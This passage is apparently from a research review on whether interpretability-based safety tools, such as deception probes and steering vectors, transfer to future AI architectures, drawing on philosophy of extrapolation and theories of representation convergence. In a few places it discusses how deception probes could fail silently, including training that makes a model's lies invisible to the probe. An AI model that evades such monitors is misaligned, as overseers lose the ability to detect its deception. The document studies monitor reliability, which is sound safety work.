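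*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared circuits in language models of about a billion parameters and found that models with different architectures and training produced the same behaviour by different means. It concluded that there is no single circuit for a given capability at this scale. The paper compares this to vision in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods, which all see but use different families of proteins. If S is a circuit, evidence that two models can do the same things is not evidence that they share S.

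### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists faced a similar problem long before AI researchers did, because they often test substances on animals to learn about humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel analysed such inferences in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews with language models in mind. The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a causal relationship carries over to the target unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. But the less a researcher knows about the target, the fewer such reasons they will have, so ignorance makes the inference easier to justify.

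Checking that the animal and the human are alike in the relevant ways leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that they are alike, researchers seem to need detailed knowledge of the causal relationship in humans, which would make the animal unnecessary. The same problem arises with future AI systems. If researchers can test a lie detector directly on a new system, they don't need to infer from older models that it will work. If they can't, it is hard to see how they could know that the new system is similar enough.

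Steel's solution is to compare selected stages of the process instead of the whole. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds, which causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically give it to people to see whether humans are more like rats or mice, but they could compare how the three species break it down. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The breakdown product also binds to DNA in rat liver cells and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers reproduced in human cells outside the body. They concluded that the rat was the better guide without observing the whole process in a human.

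This works only if researchers know which stages are likely to differ in important ways. Reiss (2017) counts a difference between two systems as important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation. For example, differences in digestion matter to a claim about toxicity, and differences in monetary institutions to a claim that printing money raises prices. An explanation of why neural networks converge would identify the features responsible for S. Researchers could then check those features in a new system, which may be much easier than repeating every safety experiment on it.

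The biologists had one advantage because humans already existed and their cells could be studied. AI researchers can't get even a partial sample from a model that nobody has built, so they can only reason about what its developers are likely to keep the same. Once the model has been trained, they can start comparing stages.

Trott argues that even if automated tools could soon search each new model for circuits upon release, they would not make extrapolation unnecessary, because researchers would still need a theory of how models differ to make sense of the results. Researchers also have to decide years in advance which tools to develop, and an automated search for a certain type of circuit is useful only if future models contain that type.

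### Recalculating an effect for new conditions

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim observe in *External Validity* (2014) that researchers usually list threats to a generalisation but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it, partly because explicit assumptions attract criticism. Their mathematical theory of transportability sets out which assumptions allow a researcher to apply an experimental result from one population to another.

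In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the effects measured in Los Angeles and weight them by New York's age distribution:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

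Here P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York, z is an age group, and y is the outcome. The term do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x instead of letting people choose it.

The same calculation works for a steering vector. Suppose adding the vector raises a model's refusal rate by 60 percentage points on short prompts and by 20 points on long ones. If half the prompts are short, the overall effect is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 points. For a new group of users who send 20% short prompts and 80% long ones, we can predict an effect of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 points without repeating the steering experiment.

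The prediction is valid only if the mechanism is unchanged, so that steering still has the same effect on each type of prompt. Suppose a developer replaces the model with one of a different architecture, in which the vector raises refusals on short prompts by only 10 points. The true effect is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 points, but the researchers could still predict 28 even if they knew the new mix of prompts exactly.

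The calculation can fail even when the model stays the same. Suppose steering worked better on short prompts only because most of them were direct requests, while most long prompts were role-play. If the new users write longer prompts but make direct requests as often as before, the overall effect is still 40 points. The original experiment recorded only prompt length, so its results fit 28 and 40 points equally well. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with an example in which language skill stands in for age, and conclude that deciding whether a result carries over "requires knowledge of the mechanisms" behind the differences between populations. Researchers face the same problem with similarity scores, which could result from shared text or from shared architecture.

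To make their assumptions explicit, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and effects in both populations and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. If researchers have to mark every variable, no experimental finding from the first population helps with the second. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for determining from any such diagram whether the populations have enough in common for the result to carry over.

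However, researchers have to know where the marks belong before they can use the procedure, and for a new architecture that is what's in dispute. The method also assumes that one causal diagram fits both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim say that researchers can relax this assumption in some cases, but that certain changes of structure need a more elaborate treatment than they provide. Replacing attention with a recurrent state could well be a change of structure. Transportability is therefore easier to apply when an existing model gets new users than when a new kind of model replaces it.

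### Which details matter: universality in physics

Physicists also use the word "universality", and for some systems they can explain it. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, describes the standard case. When water boils in a closed vessel, liquid and vapour exist side by side, but above a critical temperature of 647 kelvin the distinction between them disappears. For carbon dioxide this happens at 304 kelvin. As either fluid approaches its critical temperature from below, the difference in density between liquid and vapour, Ψ, shrinks according to the same law:

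Ψ ∝ ε^β

where ε measures how far the fluid is from its critical temperature. The exponent β is about 0.35 for both carbon dioxide and xenon. Magnets lose their magnetisation according to a law of the same form, with an exponent of about 0.32 in the standard model of a three-dimensional magnet. In the two-dimensional version, which represents a thin film, the exponent is 1/8.

In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted data for eight fluids, each rescaled by its critical values, and found that they fell on a single curve. The plot gave good reason to expect that a ninth fluid would fall on the curve too. But it gave no reason to expect that magnets would behave similarly or that thin films would not, because all eight samples were three-dimensional fluids. The similarity among today's language models might likewise depend on a property they all share, and adding more models with that property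 would not reveal it.

The explanation came from a method called the renormalisation group. In a magnet, each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, that points up or down. The physicist divides the spins into blocks of nine, say, and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way the majority did. The physicist then shrinks the result to the original spacing and repeats the process. Near the critical temperature, patches of aligned spins occur at every size, one inside another, so the process can go on for many rounds. Each round removes some microscopic detail, so systems that started out very different, for example in how strongly their atoms interact, end up with the same description. The number of dimensions and the symmetry of the ordered state still make a difference.

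The method therefore shows that the exponent depends on the number of dimensions but not on the strength of the interactions. Batterman quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who wrote that when an exponent depends on only a few factors, the theorist's job is to explain why "and subject to what provisos". A comparable explanation for neural networks would identify which changes to architecture or training preserve S and which remove it.

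Philosophers disagree about how much such an explanation must include. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, defends the view that such explanations work by citing features the different systems share, here dimension and symmetry. Batterman answers that one must also show why those features are the ones that matter. Predicting transfer requires what Batterman asks for, whoever is right about explanation in general. Today's language models share attention, similar training text and the task of predicting tokens, among other features, but a developer can't tell from a list of them which ones can change without affecting S.

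### Whether the result depends only on the shared structure

Even a complete explanation of S doesn't establish premise 4, that the safety result depends only on S. In the aflatoxin case, a biologist might be able to explain exactly why mice, rats and humans share the first phase of metabolism. But whether the poison causes cancer also depends on the second phase, so someone who knew only about the first would have made the wrong prediction for mice.

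Even if researchers could prove that every future language model will have a direction that separates true statements from false ones, a lie detector built on it would work only if the model's lies also appeared along that direction. Ying and colleagues' results for sycophantic lies suggest that further training alone can weaken this relationship. A steering vector would work only if the model's later layers used the direction to produce an answer. Barez and colleagues are suitably cautious, saying only that results "may transfer more readily" if representations converge.

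Two kinds of experiment can test premise 4. In the first, researchers remove S from a model, for instance by subtracting the direction from its activations. If the safety result disappears, it depends on S. In the second, they check whether the result also depends on anything else by comparing models that share S but differ in other ways, such as size, training or architecture. They can't test every difference, but they can concentrate on the ones that future systems are likely to have. They also need to test each safety result separately, because two tools that use the same direction may differ in what else they depend on.

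Acting on a result can also change the conditions it depends on. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year. At first almost everyone benefited. Then landowners, who now had to harvest quickly, began renting machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, and the village's system of mutual dependence broke down. What people knew about the village before the project no longer reliably described it. A developer who trains a model to score low on a deception probe takes a similar risk. The training might make the model more honest, or it might change how the model represents deception so that the probe no longer detects it.

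### Relying on a regularity without an explanation

It is sometimes reasonable to rely on a method without knowing why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because it had worked in many patients. Similarly, if a method such as linear probing has worked in every network researchers have tried, they may have good reason to use it on the next one.

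This reply succeeds when the new case differs from the old ones only in ways already tested. Trott's 36 Pythia models give good reason to expect previous-token heads in a thirty-seventh with a new seed, regardless of why those heads form. For a change of architecture, the evidence should be counted by architectures tested rather than models tested, so fifty transformers and one recurrent model count as two. If researchers repeatedly predicted that a result would carry over to a new architecture and were right each time, their record would justify some confidence about the next one, even if nobody could explain why the results carried over.

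The reply is also stronger when failures are easy to notice. A doctor can see that a patient is still in pain and try something else. If a steering vector stops working, the developer can see that it no longer changes the model's answers. But a deception probe that has stopped working gives the same reading as one attached to an honest model, so its past success is a weaker reason to keep trusting it.

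A wrong explanation can also lead to a worse prediction than no explanation. In the steering example, a researcher who believed that prompt length determined the effect would have predicted 28 points. A researcher with no theory, who assumed that nothing would change, would have predicted 40, and would have been right if the kind of request determined the effect. An explanation of convergence needs testing before anyone relies on it, and the most useful tests are cases where it predicts that S will be absent. If the truth direction comes from true statements occurring together, a transformer trained on text without that pattern should not develop one. If it does anyway, the pattern is at most one of several causes.

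## Proposed explanations of convergence and the conditions each depends on

Researchers have variously attributed the similarity between separately trained networks to the world that the data describe, the tasks or course of training, and the human choices behind the datasets. More than one of these causes may be at work, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer changes the architecture, the data or the objective. The argument for transfer depends on those predictions.

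### Many tasks, large networks and simple solutions

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al.) describes three pressures that could push networks towards the same representation. One is having to solve many tasks. A network that only has to tell dogs from trucks could rely on fur, wheels or the background, but if it also has to name breeds, judge distances and describe scenes, fewer representations will work. This pressure should be strong for language models, because predicting the next token of varied text amounts to solving many tasks at once.

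A second explanation is network size. If a best representation exists for a given objective, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to express it, so large networks should end up near it even when their architectures differ. Finally, training tends to find simple ways to fit the data, even when a large network could fit it in many complicated ways. This is partly because developers often add penalties such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias towards simplicity grows with network size.

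The argument depends on all three pressures. Size alone could make networks less alike, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Extra tasks reduce the number of solutions, but those that remain need not resemble each other. If a network's later layers are flexible enough, they can undo any reversible scrambling of an earlier layer, so each representation that solves the tasks has many scrambled versions that solve them equally well.

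That leaves only the simplicity bias to rule out the scrambled versions, and what counts as simple depends on the architecture. For example, copying a word from far back in a text takes one attention step in a transformer but many state updates in a recurrent model. The explanation therefore extends to a new architecture only if the same solutions are simple in that architecture, and Huh and colleagues do not show that they would be.

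They also limit their claim to systems trained to do well at many tasks, so a network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. They have not yet seen the same level of convergence in robotics, where slow and expensive hardware limits the training data. They acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available chips. Developers could abandon these habits, which could make today's models alike even without any of the three pressures.

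### Learners that recover the same co-occurrences

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each kind of data, such as images or text, records every event without losing information, so each event has exactly one picture and one caption. A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs chosen at random. It gives each observation a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors as evidence that the observations occurred close together.

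With enough data and successful training, the best such learner satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where f(a) is the vector for observation a, P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If sand and sea each make up 1% of observations, chance alone would make 0.01% of the pairs sand with sea. If the true figure is 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the logarithm is about 2.3.

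Because each event has exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together as often as their captions do. An image learner and a text learner therefore arrive at the same inner products, up to an additive constant. The constant cancels when we compute distances, so the distances between inputs match exactly. Under these assumptions, a researcher could move a probe between the two networks without loss.

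Huh and colleagues tested the theory on colours. They built one representation from how often colours occur together in small photographs and took others from language models. Both kinds roughly reproduced the similarities people perceive between colours. Colour is a favourable test case because text and photographs both contain a lot of information about which colours go together.

Most data don't meet the assumption that no information is lost. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech." Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how far the networks can converge. Consistent with this, they found that more detailed captions bring language and image models closer together, but their proof doesn't include the limit. The proof also requires the co-occurrence statistics to be smooth enough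 that some set of vectors can reproduce them.

The theorem implies that distances match across models, but Gröger and colleagues found much weaker evidence of convergence for distances than for neighbours. The models did not meet the theorem's assumptions, so this finding does not refute it, but the theorem also cannot guarantee that real models correspond closely enough for a tool to transfer between them.

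*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, separates two claims that discussions of the hypothesis tend to merge. The weaker claim is that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, and the stronger is that they recover the structure of reality itself. Transfer requires only the weaker claim, provided that future models receive similar observations. The stronger claim would matter if developers trained a system on very different observations, but the derivation does not support it for data that lose information.

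### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, defines an abstraction as a summary that keeps the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. For example, a person who wants to predict what a gas will do across the room needs its temperature and pressure, not the position of every molecule. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones. He argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

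Wentworth and David Lorell have since developed a mathematical account of when two agents' summaries must agree. A latent is a variable that an agent infers but does not observe. Suppose the observations divide into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent satisfies mediation if the parts are independent once its value is known, so that it captures everything one part reveals about the other. It satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to work out its value. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, at least approximately.

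For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and we split 1,000 flips into two halves. We can infer the bias from either half with near certainty (redundancy). Once we know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help us predict the other (mediation). The bias is therefore a natural latent. With only two flips, mediation still holds but redundancy fails, because we can't determine the bias from a single flip.

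The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations but may explain them differently. If Alice's latent A satisfies mediation and Bob's latent B satisfies redundancy, then A determines B. In the exact case, redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each determine B. If A left two values of B possible, observing X₁ would show which was correct and so give information about X₂ that A does not, which contradicts mediation. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other, so a dictionary can translate between them.

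The natural latents theorem doesn't depend on the agents' architecture, so it could apply to future architectures, but its conditions are demanding. The agents must predict the same observations, divide them into the same parts and agree on their probabilities. The theorem also does not show that an agent will use a natural latent whenever one exists. For example, a network trained to name the colour of a coin does not need to represent the coin's bias.

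The broader hypothesis is that such latents exist for most human concepts and that very different minds will use them. Critics question this even for gases. Temperature summarises a gas well for someone who measures bulk properties at equilibrium, but ignoring different details can give different summary variables. An agent that has different sensors or acts on a different scale may have other uses for the gas.

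Even where the theorem applies, the dictionary it guarantees may be useless for transferring a tool between networks. The dictionary translates values of one latent into values of another, but a probe reads a direction in a network's activations. Two networks could both represent whether a statement is true, one along a line and the other in a form that no linear probe can read.

### When equal predictions force equal representations

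A linear correspondence follows more directly for the last layer of a language model. Most language models compute the probability of each next token y after a text x from two vectors, one for the text, f(x), and one for the token, g(y). The probability is proportional to the exponential of their inner product. If y₀ is any fixed token, then

log [P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, makes exactly the same predictions. The left side is then the same for both models, so the right sides must be equal too. Choose as many tokens y as f(x) has entries, and stack the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. This gives L f(x) = L′ f′(x) for every text. If L is invertible, we can solve for the first model's vector:

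f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x)

A single matrix therefore converts the second model's representation of any text into the first model's. L is invertible as long as the chosen token differences point in enough independent directions, which is plausible when the vocabulary has many more tokens than the vectors have dimensions. The argument does not depend on how the models compute f(x), so it applies both to a transformer and to a Mamba model that produces its probabilities this way.

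Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and the result weakens quickly when the predictions are only nearly equal. If the logarithms of the predictions differ by an error e, the representations differ by L⁻¹e as well as by the matrix. L⁻¹ can multiply a small error by a thousand when the token vectors hardly vary along some direction.

Standard measures of prediction can also hide large differences between models on rare tokens. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million, another gives it one in a billion, and their probabilities for all other tokens are in the same proportions. The log probabilities of that token differ by 6.9, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the gap between two sets of predictions, is only about 0.000006. Two models could score almost identically on ordinary text and still differ in whatever part of their representations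 affects the rare token. Safety researchers often care about outputs that a model rarely produces, so they can't infer from similar average performance that a direction will carry over.

The argument also covers only the last layer. Huh and colleagues cite 2018 theoretical work by Balestriero and Baraniuk, which found that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations. But outputs don't fully determine what the middle layers represent, because a network can compute something there and discard it before the last layer. One model might represent that a user is mistaken while another does not, even if both produce the same polite reply.

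A change of training objective affects this explanation most directly. Reinforcement learning is meant to change a language model's outputs, so the resulting model no longer makes the same predictions as its base version, and the argument gives no reason to expect a linear map between the two models' representations. Training on new data has a similar effect if the models then predict different continuations of the same text.

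### Learning dynamics

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and the course of training helps decide which way each one finds. The smallest example multiplies an input x by a weight a to get a hidden value h = ax, then multiplies this by a second weight b to get the output. Training adjusts both weights until ab reaches some target s. If the loss is half the squared error and the training steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

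da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Multiplying the first rate by a and the second by b gives the same quantity, so a² and b² change by the same amount and a² − b² stays constant throughout training.

The same network can be given two inputs, one with a target of 4 and the other with a target of 1, and a separate pair of weights for each. If all the weights start just above zero, a² − b² stays close to zero for each pair, so a and b end up nearly equal. The hidden weights become about 2 and 1, and the hidden layer represents the input with the larger target more strongly. Any other network that starts with small positive weights ends up with nearly the same hidden weights. But if both hidden weights start at 10 and both output weights at zero, the hidden weights barely move, and training adjusts the output weights to about 0.4 and 0.1. This network produces the same outputs as the first,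 but its hidden layer still represents the two inputs about equally strongly, as it did before training.

Researchers call learning rich when the starting weights are small and lazy when they are large. The task shapes the representation only in the rich case, so convergence depends on how developers set the starting weights. In this example, weight decay shrinks the difference a² − b², which moves a lazy network towards the arrangement of a rich one. This is a concrete example of the simplicity bias that Huh and colleagues invoke. Adam and other optimisers that rescale each weight's steps separately need not keep a² − b² constant, so the prediction may also depend on the optimiser.

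In 2024 Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe proposed a more general theory in *When Representations Align*. They assumed only that a network's maps from input to hidden layer and from hidden layer to output are smooth, and flexible enough that the architecture hardly restricts them. From this they derived how the distance between two inputs' hidden representations changes during training. The theory described aspects of this process in networks with different architectures and activation functions, and reproduced behaviour like rich and lazy learning.

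The theory assumes flexibility, so it fails when the architecture strongly limits what a layer can represent, for instance because the layer is narrow or too few layers come before it. The representation then depends on that limit as well as on the task. The fixed size of a state-space model's hidden state might be such a limit for long texts. Van Rossem and Saxe call theirs an effective theory, meant to capture overall behaviour without modelling every weight. It can predict similar distances between simple inputs, but not which concepts a language model will form.

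### What capable agents must represent

If some tasks can't be done well without certain internal distinctions, every capable system must make those distinctions, whatever its architecture. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves several such results, called selection theorems. They concern an agent that bets on what will happen if it takes certain actions in an environment it may only partly observe.

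The key quantity is regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent misses. Suppose an event has a 90% chance. An agent that always bets on it succeeds 90% of the time, while one that bets against it a tenth of the time succeeds 82% of the time, for a regret of about 0.09. If the event has a 51% chance, an agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore shows that an agent gets the clear cases right, but is little evidence of how it handles cases with nearly even odds.

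The same reasoning applies to memory. For example, a robot might be in one of two corridors that look identical. Turning left leads to the exit 90% of the time in one corridor and 10% in the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish how it got there, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret across the two is at least 0.44. A robot with lower regret must remember something about its route. The proof applies equally to transformers and recurrent models because it depends only on how well the agent bets.

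The theorems also show that an agent that makes only simple bets for or against an event can have zero regret without distinguishing a 60% chance from a 90% chance, because the best bet is the same in both cases. To recover the probabilities from the agent's behaviour, a researcher has to offer it a choice between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeat the choice with different chances.

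Under Nayebi's convergence result, two agents' memories must correspond one to one if the agents face the same tests, their regret approaches zero, and two further conditions hold. First, whenever two histories call for different confident bets, some test must expose an agent that confuses them. Second, each agent must be minimal, meaning its memory makes only the distinctions the tests require.

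Minimality is a strong requirement because a large language model may store many details that a given set of tests doesn't need, and the theorem doesn't constrain those details. The correspondence can also be any reversible recoding, which need not keep nearby representations close together or preserve directions. Nayebi's blog post *What Capable Agents Must Know* reports that separate work found a linear map to be enough in modern deep networks. That would be an empirical addition to the theorem, and the linearity would still need an explanation.

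These results hold across architectures as long as the agent remains competent. They depend heavily on the data and the objective, which together determine the tests. An agent need not make a distinction that never affects its success, so a developer who wants to know whether a future system will represent that a user holds a false belief has reason to check whether its training tasks ever depend on noticing this.

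### Data and tasks chosen by people

Today's networks may instead have similar representations because people supplied their training data. People photograph and write about what matters to them, so photographs and text largely cover the same human-scale objects, actions and social relations. A vision model and a language model could then form similar representations of cars because people both photograph and describe cars, even if other ways of dividing the world into categories would work just as well.

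In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that the representations in brains and artificial networks depend on each system's constraints, including its senses, goals and resources, and that two systems have similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap. For an artificial network, the constraints include architecture, training data and objective. The hypothesis takes its name from biology, where an organism's umwelt is the part of the world that it can perceive and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but they cannot see red.

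Bosch and colleagues argue that systems differ in systematic ways, whereas the differences should look like random error if every good system approaches one best representation. For example, many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape, and classifiers that perform better do not always resemble the brain more closely. Bosch and colleagues also note that studies of convergence have mostly compared convolutional networks and transformers trained on ordinary photographs or text. Studying recurrent networks, other kinds of data and other objectives might reveal separate clusters of systems that are similar to each other but not to today's models.

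A supporter of the Platonic view could reply that these differences are between narrow systems and that training on everything would remove them. Bosch and colleagues doubt this and expect that a model covering every Umwelt would still have to select the information relevant to each one. Even a collection of all existing data would contain only what human instruments recorded. But the term "constraints" in their own hypothesis is broad enough to fit almost any result after the fact. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to say in advance which constraint matters and how much similarity will disappear when it changes.

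*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on an AI alignment forum, proposes that abstractions converge as body shapes do in evolution, when learners face similar pressures in similar environments. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different. But that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like them. The post suggests that convergence between learners may likewise break down if the architecture or training changes. It points out that most evidence for natural abstractions supports this weaker claim equally well.

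An ordinary image classifier agrees with people about photographs of apples, but changing the pixels by an amount people barely notice can make it label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image together and required consistent answers across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. When a picture of a cloud was altered so that the classifier would label it a mountain, for instance, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white became snow. The agreement between people and ordinary classifiers had therefore depended on the images being natural, and whether a network learned a human-like concept depended partly on how it received its input.

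This matters for transferring safety tools between models because two models might represent honesty in ways that agree on ordinary text, then diverge when training rewards one of them for exploiting the difference. A commenter on the post, defending natural abstractions, answers that the important pressures are to predict well and to save time and memory, and that almost every learner faces them. The disagreement is about whether those pressures are enough to produce a given concept. They may well be enough for the concept of a solid object, which makes the world much easier to compress, but even this commenter doubts that they are enough for a concept such as "good".

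### A comparison of 162 image models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested which properties of a model are associated with sharing representations with other models. They ran 22,248 photographs of everyday objects through 162 image models and measured how similar each model's representations were for every pair of photographs. They then summarised each model's similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a non-negative weight. For example, one dimension might give high weights to all the animals.

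To measure how widely each dimension recurs, they matched the dimensions of every pair of models one to one and averaged how well each dimension agreed with its counterparts. They used shuffled photographs to correct the scores, so that 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means the dimension appears in every model. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so the highest score was about 64% of what was achievable.

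The dimensions that recurred across many models mostly grouped photographs by meaning. Human raters could find no common theme in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. But the dimensions specific to one model accounted for as much of that model's similarity structure as the widely recurring ones, so a researcher who studied only the shared dimensions would miss a large part of each model.

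How widely a model's dimensions recurred in other models was almost uncorrelated with its number of parameters (0.08) and its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). This counts against a simple version of the capacity hypothesis, on which larger models should share more with others. It does not rule out that large models resemble each other, because Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's agreement over all the other models, including small ones.

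The architecture comparison covered 64 models trained on the same images to do the same task: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and 3 hybrids. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.33 after correction for multiple comparisons, about 0.07 without it). Architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation between models, but the 95% confidence interval reached 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible. None of the four groups was recurrent.

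The training objective mattered in one comparison, in which Mahner and colleagues analysed 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different visual tasks. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation between the networks. The dimensions of networks trained to recognise objects or scenes recurred most widely, and those of a network trained to remove noise from images recurred least widely. According to the paper's abstract, differences in objective do not explain the recurrence. That is true of the paper's comparisons of self-supervised training methods, but not of this one.

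The results for training data were mixed. Six models trained on ImageNet and six trained on a much larger version of it scored about the same. Seven models that shared an architecture and objective but were trained on different collections of web images also had similar scores. But among four other models that differed only in their training data, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106. The variety of the data may therefore matter more than the amount, as the argument from many tasks implies.

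Models with more widely recurring dimensions also better predicted the activity of neurons in macaque visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). After nine models were further trained to match human judgements of similarity, the dimensions of eight recurred more widely. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the visual world itself shapes both brains and models. Human selection of the data would explain the results equally well, because the test photographs show objects that people have names for, and most of the models learned from images that people chose. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require models trained on data with little human selection, such as microscope images or recordings of echolocation.

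### Predictions and tests

Most tests so far concern image models or comparisons between images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict how an environment changes in response to actions, which is the setting closest to Nayebi's theorems. The mathematical results hold under their assumptions, but experiments need to establish whether real networks satisfy those assumptions. The table lists what each explanation predicts about the structure models share and what researchers have tested.

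| Explanation | If the architecture changes | If the data change | If the objective changes | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, capacity and simplicity | It remains in large models, if the new architecture finds the same solutions simple | It remains if the data are varied and informative | It remains for general objectives but may disappear for narrow ones | Partly tested: task type and variety of data mattered in some of Mahner and colleagues' comparisons, but size did not |
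| Co-occurrence in an idealised world | It remains if the model can learn the co-occurrences | It remains if both datasets record the same events without loss | Proved only for certain contrastive objectives | Colours and detailed captions support it; calibrated distances between real models do not show the predicted match |
| Natural latents | It remains if both agents use natural latents | It remains if the agents agree about the same observations | It may disappear if the new task doesn't need the latent | The theorem has a proof; the hypothesis about human concepts lacks a direct test |
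| Equal predictions | It remains in the last layer, if the output has the same mathematical form | It remains only where predictions stay the same | It may disappear, because the predictions change | Exact case proved; similar average performance is not enough |
| Learning dynamics | It remains if the layer is flexible enough | It changes with the task that the data define | It changes with the new target outputs | Tested in networks with several architectures, mostly for distances between inputs |
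| Capability | It remains if the agent is equally competent | It remains for distinctions that the tests still require | It remains for distinctions that the tests still require | Proved under its conditions; minimality is doubtful for large models |
| Shared human data and constraints | It may weaken, depending on how much the architecture constrains learning | It weakens as the data become less like today's human data | It weakens as the goals become less alike | Partly tested: narrow data and tasks reduced the overlap, but data without human selection remain largely untested |

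## Modular addition as a test of what an explanation must specify

Most explanations of convergence in large models remain hard to test because nobody can work out everything such a model computes. Modular addition is simple enough that researchers can almost do this for networks trained on it. In arithmetic modulo p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output c = (a + b) mod p. Separately trained networks solve this task in similar ways, and researchers can say quite precisely what the networks share and how they differ, and can partly explain why.

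### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon memorised the training pairs, but only after about 10,000 passes through them did they answer the other pairs correctly, a delay known as grokking. From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues recovered the following algorithm:

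1. The embedding, a table that gives each input number its vector, places a on a circle at the angle wa by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. The attention and later layers multiply these values to find the cosine and sine of the combined angle, for example cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
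4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Suppose p = 5, a = 2, b = 4 and k = 1. Each step around the circle is 72°, so a sits at 144° and b at 288°. The angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of the number 1. The table shows the scores for this frequency and for k = 2, the only other distinct frequency when p = 5.

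| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Total | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but together they separate it much more clearly from the wrong ones. This matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and only frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

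The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any of these frequencies from the output made the network's performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. The algorithm therefore describes what the network uses to produce its answers, as well as what a researcher can read from it.

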